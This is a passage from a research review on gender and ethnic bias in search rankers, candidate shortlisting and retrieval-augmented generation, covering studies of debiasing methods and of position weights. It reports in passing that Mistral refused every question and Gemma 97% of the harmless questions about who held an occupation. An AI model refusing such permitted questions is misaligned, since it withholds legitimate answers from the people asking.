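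This suggests that training judgements affect a ranker's bias, but it doesn't show that the judges were biased. The 2021 study found 58% more queries about men than about women, and an uneven mix of queries could also make a ranker favour one gender. Balanced examples might also correct associations the ranker learned in pre-training.

### Pre-trained language representations

The 2020 experiment with pre-trained word vectors suggests that pre-training contributes to the bias. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of their five dense retrievers to find out how a gendered word changes a document's score.

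The method requires pairs of texts that differ in one word at the same position, so Chen and colleagues edited the Grep-BiasIR texts. The models split "moms" into two pieces but treat "parents" as one, for example, so "moms" became "mothers". For each pair, the researchers then took three steps:

1. They ran the model on both versions and stored its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer.
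2. They ran the lower-scoring version again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the higher-scoring version.
3. They measured how far the score moved toward that of the higher-scoring version.

If swapping an activation moves the score, that part of the model carries information about the gendered word. The effect is:

Effect = (score after the swap − lower score) / √[1 + (higher score − lower score)²]

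The effects are not shares of the gap, although Chen and colleagues describe an effect of 1 as accounting for the whole gap. Under this formula, closing a gap of 1 gives an effect of 0.71, and closing a gap of 0.1 gives 0.10.

The gendered word already had an effect at the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each word before the first layer processes them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates there. This is almost bound to be true, since the two texts differ only in that word, and swapping its embedding amounts to swapping the word. The result can't show whether the embedding got its gender associations from pre-training or from later training on relevance judgements. Comparing the same model before and after that later training would help show which.

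The later layers are more informative. Chen and colleagues swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. In most of the models, the signal reached the final representation through a few heads in the last two layers, but in MiniLM it was spread over more heads. Replacing the output of these heads with its average reduced the score gaps, especially between male and female versions.

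Switching off these heads did not reduce the largest gaps in comparisons with the neutral version. In those pairs, the neutral word often also matched the query. The heads also attended more to query words when the document was relevant. Since a dense retriever encodes the document without seeing the query, the heads presumably pick out words important to the document's topic. Because they carry information about both gender and relevance, switching them off could make the ranker less accurate.

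Chen and colleagues then tried to steer the models by taking the average difference between the activations for two gendered versions, multiplying it by a number between −5 and 5, and adding the result while the model ran. At the late attention heads, multipliers of one sign shifted the preference toward the female version and those of the other sign shifted it toward the male version. At the embeddings, both signs reduced the gap between versions. Adding a true gender direction should widen the gap with one sign and narrow it with the other, so the embedding change may just have blurred the word. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this change acts as noise and how steering affects retrieval accuracy.

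A ranker's sensitivity to gendered words may explain little of the bias in its results. In a pilot test, Rekabsaz and colleagues removed gendered words from queries and passages, but the rankings did not become fairer. This fits the earlier finding that swapping male and female words across a collection hardly changed the top results. If passages about men still rank high without their gendered words, the ranker must be responding to something else in them, such as their subject or style.

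### The searchers' own queries

People often mention a feature only when it is unusual, so they ask for a "green banana" but rarely for a "yellow banana". Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023), in *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, tested whether people treat gender this way when they search. They showed participants a document about women or men and asked for a query that would bring it to the top of the results.

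In the main study, which had 400 UK participants, the 214 people in the control group mentioned gender in 86% of queries for documents that went against a stereotype, such as one about female CEOs, and in 43% of queries for documents that fitted a stereotype. An earlier pilot with 224 US participants found a smaller difference, 81% compared with 62%. The main study used the eight documents with the largest differences in the pilot, so its 43-point difference probably overstates the typical gap.

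People left out gender most often when searching for documents about men on stereotypically male topics, mentioning it in only 34% of queries. On those topics, male participants mentioned men in 28% of queries, compared with 48% for female participants. The other 186 participants first read a text about bias in search engines, which made no overall difference. The gap narrowed slightly but not significantly for men, and widened for women.

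This habit could bias a ranker that learns from clicks. Suppose 100 people want pages about female nurses and 100 want pages about male nurses. At the rates in the main study, 57 people in the first group and 14 in the second would leave gender out of the query. Four out of five clicks following these queries would go to pages about women, or two out of three at the pilot's rates, although equal numbers of people wanted each kind of page. The MS MARCO judgements come from people who assess passages for a given query, so this explanation applies less directly to rankers trained on them.

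The pattern is less clear in real searches. In *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, Raj, Craswell and colleagues (2023) collected about 4.7 million cases from Bing's 2021 logs in which someone added a gender to an earlier search, such as changing "ADHD symptoms" to "ADHD symptoms for women". Women's terms made up 54% of the additions. Such changes were almost 16 times as common as average in shopping and fashion, where women and men both often need to specify a gender.

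If people mainly named the unexpected gender, they would usually add "men" to queries associated with women and "women" to queries associated with men. They did this for "hair salon" and "signs of heart problems", but added the expected gender for "baby doll dress". The relationship was weak, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.2 in every topic. Raj and colleagues conclude that neither this habit nor a shortage of one gender in the first results is enough to explain the changes.

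Adding a gender helped people find what they wanted. In 62% of cases where they clicked on a result after changing the query, that result had been missing from the first results page. But the logs leave out anyone whose first query already brought up the expected gender, so they can't be used to count such searches. In 13% of cases, people clicked on a query that Bing had recommended, so a search engine also influences the wording it may later learn from.

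### Removing the bias and the cost in accuracy

Attempts to reduce bias also provide evidence of where it comes from. If changing one part of a ranker removes most of its bias, that part probably contributes to the bias, although the change can also compensate for bias from elsewhere. Any resulting loss of accuracy suggests how useful gender information was to the ranker.

Rekabsaz and colleagues used adversarial training. They attached a second network to a BERT reranker. This network uses the reranker's internal representation of a query and passage to predict whether the text is gendered. They trained the reranker to predict relevance well while making the second network's predictions fail. The second network only distinguishes gendered from neutral text, so the method does not specifically target a preference for men over women.

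In *A Light-weight Strategy for Restraining Gender Biases in Neural Rankers*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022) changed only the training examples. For each query, a ranker learns from a relevant passage and 20 passages treated as irrelevant, which are usually selected at random from BM25's results. The researchers instead chose 12 of the 20 from the most gendered passages BM25 had found. Accuracy fell significantly when they chose more than 12 this way.

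Afzali and colleagues changed a trained ranker without retraining it. Their Backpack model represents each word as a combination of several "sense" vectors, which capture different aspects of the word. They compared these vectors for word pairs such as "he" and "she" to find the two senses that separate the genders most clearly, then halved the influence of those two senses.

The table gives each measure before and after the change. Higher is better for NFaiRR and MRR, and closer to zero is better for ARaB.

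| Method | Queries | NFaiRR | ARaB, top 10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fairest version | 215 | 0.854 → 0.931 | – | 0.216 → 0.160 |
| Adversarial training, balanced version | 215 | 0.854 → 0.900 | – | 0.216 → 0.215 |
| Gendered training examples, BERT-Base | 215 | 0.878 → 0.955 | 0.028 → 0.025 | 0.223 → 0.227 |
| Gendered training examples, BERT-Base | 1,765 | 0.776 → 0.867 | 0.128 → 0.097 | 0.349 → 0.327 |
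| Backpack, two senses halved | 1,765 for bias, general set for MRR | – | 0.064 → 0.056 | 0.334 → 0.325 |

The adversarial method achieved 60% of its largest fairness gain with almost no loss of accuracy. Achieving the remaining 40% lowered MRR by a quarter. The stronger training this required may have removed gender information that the reranker needed, or it may have also damaged other information. Rekabsaz and colleagues trained 80 versions of this model and used cross-validation to choose among them, so a developer who trains just one may get worse results.

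Choosing gendered passages as negative examples in training makes results more neutral, but this is weak evidence of where the original bias came from, because training a ranker to treat gendered passages as usually wrong would raise NFaiRR whatever the cause. On the 215 queries, BERT-Base's male lean fell by only 9%, even though its results became much more neutral. Bigdeli and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training on a smaller BERT model and found that theirs produced more neutral results and kept more accuracy, but adversarial training reduced the male lean further.

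*Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases* (SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2022) builds a measure of gender bias into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *De-biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking* places this method among those meant to reduce bias while maintaining accuracy. Like the gendered training examples, the method adds a training signal against biased passages, so its success would not show where the bias came from either.

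The Backpack experiment is more informative because it changes only how the model represents words. Halving the two most gendered senses reduced the male lean by about an eighth, so these senses seem to account for some of the bias. The remaining lean of 0.056 is close to BM25's 0.063 in the same study, so much of it may come from the documents, although other senses could also carry gender information.

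A small loss of accuracy suggests that the removed information contributed little to a ranker's accuracy. The evidence is strongest for the 215 queries, where two of the methods greatly increased neutrality with almost no change in MRR. Gender should be irrelevant to those queries, so the rankers' sensitivity to it was probably not helping. Since MRR depends on human judgements, the result is also weak evidence against a strong bias in those judgements. If the judges had consistently preferred gendered passages, avoiding such passages should have lowered MRR.

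On the 1,765 queries, the gendered training examples lowered MRR by about 7%, so avoiding gendered passages can mean missing good answers. Averages over ordinary queries can hide larger losses on the gendered ones. BERT-Base lost 2.8% of its MRR on the general MS MARCO set, where only about 7% of queries mention a gender. If the whole loss came from those queries and their MRR started at the average, it would have dropped by about 40%. Developers should measure accuracy on gendered queries separately before using any of these methods.

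## Does fairer exposure lead to fairer outcomes?

Position weights estimate attention, but attention only helps an applicant if it leads to an interview or a job. Using exposure to judge the fairness of outcomes means assuming that equally suitable groups with equal exposure will be chosen equally often. This assumption can be wrong if readers don't move down the list as the browsing model predicts, or if they respond differently to women and men, or to locals and foreigners, after seeing them. At Jobindex, for example, contacts were more equal than exposure. Experimenters can test the assumption by changing the order of a list and recording whom people choose.

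### Shortlisting from three rankings

Fabris, Rus and colleagues asked 142 people in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs each (*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, published online in December 2025). Each list had 10 or 20 candidates, and participants chose one or three, which produced more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes. The study tested ethnicity, not gender. Half of the candidates had European names and half had non-European names, and the researchers gave both groups the same range of experience, education and skills.

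Each participant saw lists ranked in three ways. The first ranked candidates by fitness for the job, as rated by other people who could not see names, employers or schools. The other two kept the fitness order within the European and non-European groups but favoured one group when merging them. The discriminatory ranking filled each place with the next European with 80% probability, and the favourable ranking did the same with the next non-European.

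Participants chose from the bottom half of the list 18% of the time when the candidates' fitness varied a lot and 31% of the time when it varied little. The 18% figure partly reflects candidate quality, because the best candidates were usually near the top. The 31% figure is better evidence of position bias, because those candidates were about equally fit and an unbiased reader would have chosen from the bottom half 50% of the time. Logarithmic weights fit the 31% figure fairly well, since they give the bottom half about 35% of the exposure.

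The page design also affected which candidates participants chose. They chose from the bottom half 27% of the time when the page showed full profiles and 22% when they had to click for details. Telling them that an AI had selected the candidates made no reliable difference.

To compare outcomes, Fabris and colleagues used the relative gap between the groups' chances of being shortlisted:

Disparity = (European rate − non-European rate) / the higher of the two rates

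| Conditions | Discriminatory ranking | Fitness ranking | Favourable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Strong position bias | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Weak position bias | 0.04 | – | 0.00 |

A disparity of 0.41 means that non-Europeans were shortlisted at 59% of the European rate. The discriminatory and favourable rankings gave their preferred groups equally large advantages in exposure. If choices had depended only on exposure, the favourable ranking would have produced a disparity of about −0.41 under strong position bias, but it only raised the non-European shortlisting rate to the European rate.

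The researchers classified conditions as having strong or weak position bias based on where the chosen candidates had appeared in the list, so the order was bound to matter more in the strong group. (The paper's written definition swaps the two labels, probably by mistake.) But this classification does not explain why the advantage worked in only one direction.

One possible explanation is that a better position helps non-Europeans as much as a worse one hurts them, but they start at a disadvantage. If their relative chance is 0.76 in a neutral list, and a better or worse order multiplies or divides it by 1.29, the disparities are 0.41 in the worse order, 0.24 in the neutral one and 0.02 in the better one, close to the observed figures. Fabris and colleagues suggest instead that recruiters only examine candidates who seem promising enough, and that a low rank and signs of foreignness both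 make a candidate seem less promising. The near-zero disparities under weak position bias fit their explanation better, since a fixed disadvantage should have appeared there too.

Only some non-Europeans were disadvantaged. Those with European employers and schools were shortlisted 18% of the time, about the same as Europeans at 17%. Recent migrants, who had foreign employers and schools and described their experience in less common terms, were shortlisted 12% of the time. The people who rated fitness without seeing names or organisations also gave the migrants slightly lower scores, so wording probably explains part of the gap. Measuring exposure for non-Europeans as a single group would hide the difference between these two groups.

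The participants were crowd workers, and the two manipulated rankings were more extreme than most fairness algorithms would produce. The researchers also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience, most of whom read from the top down. Four said that rank and demographics would not affect their choices. Five stressed that candidates at the top would get a closer look because recruiters have little time.

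### When reordering helped women

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied gender by having 1,079 US crowd workers act as employers. The candidate lists came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for short jobs, and each had seven men and three women. Participants chose four people, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. They saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or an order produced by DetGreedy, the algorithm LinkedIn uses to balance its lists.

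DetGreedy put the women at ranks 2, 4 and 6 in every list. This raised their average share of exposure from 21% to 31% under logarithmic weights. The table shows how women's share of the choices changed, averaged over the three jobs.

| Candidates | First choice, TaskRabbit order → DetGreedy | All four choices |
|---|---|---|
| Men had completed far more tasks | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
| Women's records were as good or better | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |
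| Nearly everyone was a beginner | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |

After reordering, women had the same exposure in all three sets, but their share of first choices ranged from 14% to 56%. A supporter of proportional exposure might accept much of this difference, because the women in the second set had better records. But an analyst could not have predicted from exposure alone how often employers would choose the women.

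Sühr and colleagues conclude that reordering helped most in the third set, where women had similar profiles to men but lower ranks. That is true across all four choices, but for the first choice alone, the largest gain was in the second set, where women were already popular. Employers choosing four people from a list of ten often picked the strong women anyway, so moving them up mainly changed who was picked first. Reordering may therefore matter more when an employer is hiring one person than when drawing up a shortlist.

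Another version of the experiment swapped every candidate's gender but kept the profiles and positions the same. In TaskRabbit's order for moving jobs, the three women received 10% of first choices, while men with the same profiles in the same positions received 17%, so equal exposure did not lead to equal outcomes for otherwise identical candidates. After reordering, the figures were 28% for women and 26% for men. For event staffing and shopping, women in the minority received more of the four choices than men in the minority, so the preference depended on the job.

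Sühr and colleagues write that employers' persistent gender preferences weaken the effect of fair ranking in jobs such as moving. Their figures don't support this well. Although women still received the smallest share of the four choices in moving jobs, reordering raised their share of first choices there by 17 percentage points, compared with 13 for event staffing and 7 for shopping.

In a sample of written explanations, about one in eight participants said they had deliberately balanced women and men. This could make choices less dependent on the ranking. Crowd workers who know that researchers are studying their decisions may do it more often than real employers. The page also showed all ten candidates without scrolling, which probably weakened the effect of position.

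### Equal shortlists and unbiased managers

Equal visibility may not lead to equal hiring, even when nobody is biased. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) study a process in which an algorithm shortlists equal numbers of women and men, and a manager then hires the best people on the shortlist.

Suppose that 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, with the same distribution of ability, and the algorithm shortlists the best ten of each. If the manager scores people exactly as the algorithm does, he or she will hire the ten best of the original 100, who are all on the shortlist. On average, that is seven men and three women, the same as without the equal shortlist. If the manager's scores are unrelated to the algorithm's, the men and women on the shortlist are equally likely to be hired, so the manager will hire five of each on average. The more closely the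 manager and the algorithm agree, the less the equal shortlist changes who gets hired.

Reordering a list does not change whom an employer chooses if the employer reads every profile and agrees with the ranker's scores. Better positions help candidates when employers stop reading early, trust the order or look for different qualities from those the ranker scores.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested their theory using records of nearly 800,000 applicants to more than 3,600 job postings at eight technology firms. In their simulations, equal shortlists had a negligible effect for some jobs and a larger one for others, depending mainly on how closely the two sets of scores agreed. They propose shortlisting people whom managers would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the managers' own criteria. In the simulations, this substantially raised the share of women hired with little loss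 of quality. The firms did not try it in real hiring, where managers might respond differently.

### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The language model usually receives only the top few documents, so those below the cutoff have no influence on the answer. It receives those few together as one input, whereas browsing models assume that a person reads down a list and stops when satisfied.

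In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) moved one relevant passage through a set of irrelevant ones to test the effect of position. Qwen 7B, a small open model, answered 500 questions more accurately when the passage was near the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. Weights that fall at every rank cannot reproduce this pattern, because they give the last place the least value.

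Trappolini and colleagues therefore designed a measure that learns its position weights from the model's answers, with one set for the benefit of relevant passages and another for the harm done by misleading ones. They also made a simpler version that ignores position. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) notes that the simpler version performs almost as well. This suggests that which passages the model receives may matter more than their order, at least for accuracy.

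### Position weights fitted to a model's answers

Researchers can use the same idea to study gender bias. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) gave four open models one or more biographies, then asked them questions that offered a choice between a woman and a man. Both people had the occupation named in the question, so neither answer was better.

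For settings with several biographies, the researchers controlled the probability that each position held a woman's biography. They tried many combinations, recorded the answers and fitted this formula:

Output bias = w(1) × b(1) + w(2) × b(2) + … + w(k) × b(k) + L + error

Here b(r) is the share of questions with a woman's biography at position r minus the share with a man's. Output bias is the share of questions answered with the woman minus the share answered with the man. The weight w(r) measures how strongly the gender at position r affects the answer, and L is the model's own gender bias.

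Apart from L and the error, this is the difference between women's and men's exposure, with weights estimated from the reader's choices instead of taken from a browsing model. L plays a similar role to an employer's preference for one group. If L is not zero, the answers are still unequal when women and men appear equally often at every position.

In 17 of 24 settings, the formula predicted output bias for combinations it had not been fitted to. The settings covered gender and political bias, four models, and two, three or five documents. In the gender tests, Llama relied most on early positions and Qwen on later ones, while Gemma and Mistral weighted positions more evenly. Each position had less effect when there were more documents. With five documents, some weights were negative, so a woman's biography in that position made the model slightly more likely to choose the man. Zhao and colleagues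 suggest that redundant or conflicting information may cause this.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose every question comes with a woman's biography followed by two men's, and the model has no gender preference of its own. Logarithmic weights, scaled to add up to 1, predict an almost balanced output bias of −0.06. If the model's actual weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bias is +0.20. If those weights are reversed, the bias is −0.80, which means the model names a man in 90% of its answers.

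About three quarters of the biographies in the actual collection described men, and the search system put a man's biography first for 90% of questions. The table shows the output bias for gender, where negative values indicate bias towards men.

| Model | No documents | One document | Five documents | Five documents, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.07 | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.13 |
| Gemma | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
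| Mistral | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.50 | −0.15 |
| Qwen | −0.26 | −0.79 | −0.48 | −0.09 |

Mistral's and Gemma's low scores without documents are not evidence of fairness, because Mistral refused all the questions and Gemma refused 97% of them. With five documents, Gemma still refused 54%, so its score of −0.42 makes it look more balanced than its answers were. If all its other replies named one of the two people, about 95% of them named the man.

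The correction in the last column uses the fitted weights to choose and order the documents. It adjusts each document's relevance score at every position:

Adjusted score = relevance − μ × w(r) × a

The value of a is +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's, and μ sets the strength and direction of the correction. The algorithm tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant set of documents for which the formula predicts an output bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

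Bias fell in all 12 gender settings and reached the target range in nine. The three that missed it all involved five documents, so the formula seems less reliable when the model is given more documents. The correction also made the selected documents somewhat less relevant, since the collection had fewer women to choose from. On a scale where 1 is the most relevant selection from 20 candidates and 0 the least, the corrected selections scored between 0.83 and 0.99.

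### Topics with opposite biases

In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, posted in October, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) added "both" as a possible reply. Each question again named a woman and a man who were both correct answers, so "both" was the right response. They measured bias as the share of replies naming only the man minus the share naming only the woman.

Over about 144,000 test queries from a question-answering dataset, Llama 3 8B named only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2%. These rates were nearly equal overall, but the direction of the bias varied by topic. Men had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points in questions about actors and filmmakers, while women had an advantage of 3.6 points in questions about human rights and 4.1 in questions about Southeast Asia. The average gap over nine topics, ignoring direction, was 1.7 points.

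These gaps are far smaller than those in the biography experiment, probably in part because the model could choose "both" and the search system usually found the articles on both people. The results therefore don't conflict, but neither gives a general figure for gender bias in generated answers.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved documents predicted the bias in the answers. For each topic, they compared how often the woman's and the man's articles were among the five documents given to the model. The woman's article appeared more often in eight of the nine topics, yet the model favoured the man in four. It favoured the person whose article appeared more often in only four topics, no better than guessing. Most differences in retrieval were below three percentage points, so this is weak evidence that retrieval has no influence. But it shows that small differences in exposure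 are a poor predictor of bias in the answers.

In one dataset, balancing the top five documents by gender raised the average gap from 1.69 to 1.93 points. In another, based on TREC's Wikipedia articles, it lowered the gap from 1.56 to 1.12 points and improved accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that balancing helped in the second dataset partly because it replaced articles that were not about people, which had filled about a third of the places.

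Their own method trains a separate reranker for each topic, using the language model's answers instead of gender labels on documents. They show the model one document at a time, sample five replies, and record how often it names the woman or the man. If a topic favours men, they train the reranker to prefer documents that lead the model to name the woman, and the reverse if it favours women. This reduced the average gap by 51% in the first dataset and 40% in the second, with no loss of accuracy. A single reranker for all topics did not reduce the gap in the first dataset, because it shifted rankings in the direction that most topics needed. With two other language models, the method reduced the gap by 31% and 33%.

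### Whether human position weights still apply

Position weights based on human attention are a poor default for language models, because the last position can matter more than the middle, and the positions a model relies on differ between models and can change with the subject. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen relied on all positions about equally for political questions but more on later ones for gender. Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger systems in use in late 2026 may behave differently, which is another reason to measure their position weights directly.

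An analyst can measure the position weights by varying which documents appear at each position, much as search engines swap results to measure human attention. The measurements should use the same model, number of documents and kind of question as the system under study. Without measurements, equal weights are a reasonable starting point, since ignoring position hardly affected the accuracy measure. However, nobody has shown that equal weights work as well for fairness.

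Measuring outcomes directly is also much easier with a language model than with an employer. An analyst can ask the model thousands of questions and count whom it names, without waiting months for hiring decisions. Position weights are then mainly useful for deciding which documents to change, and the analyst can ask the questions again to check whether the change worked.
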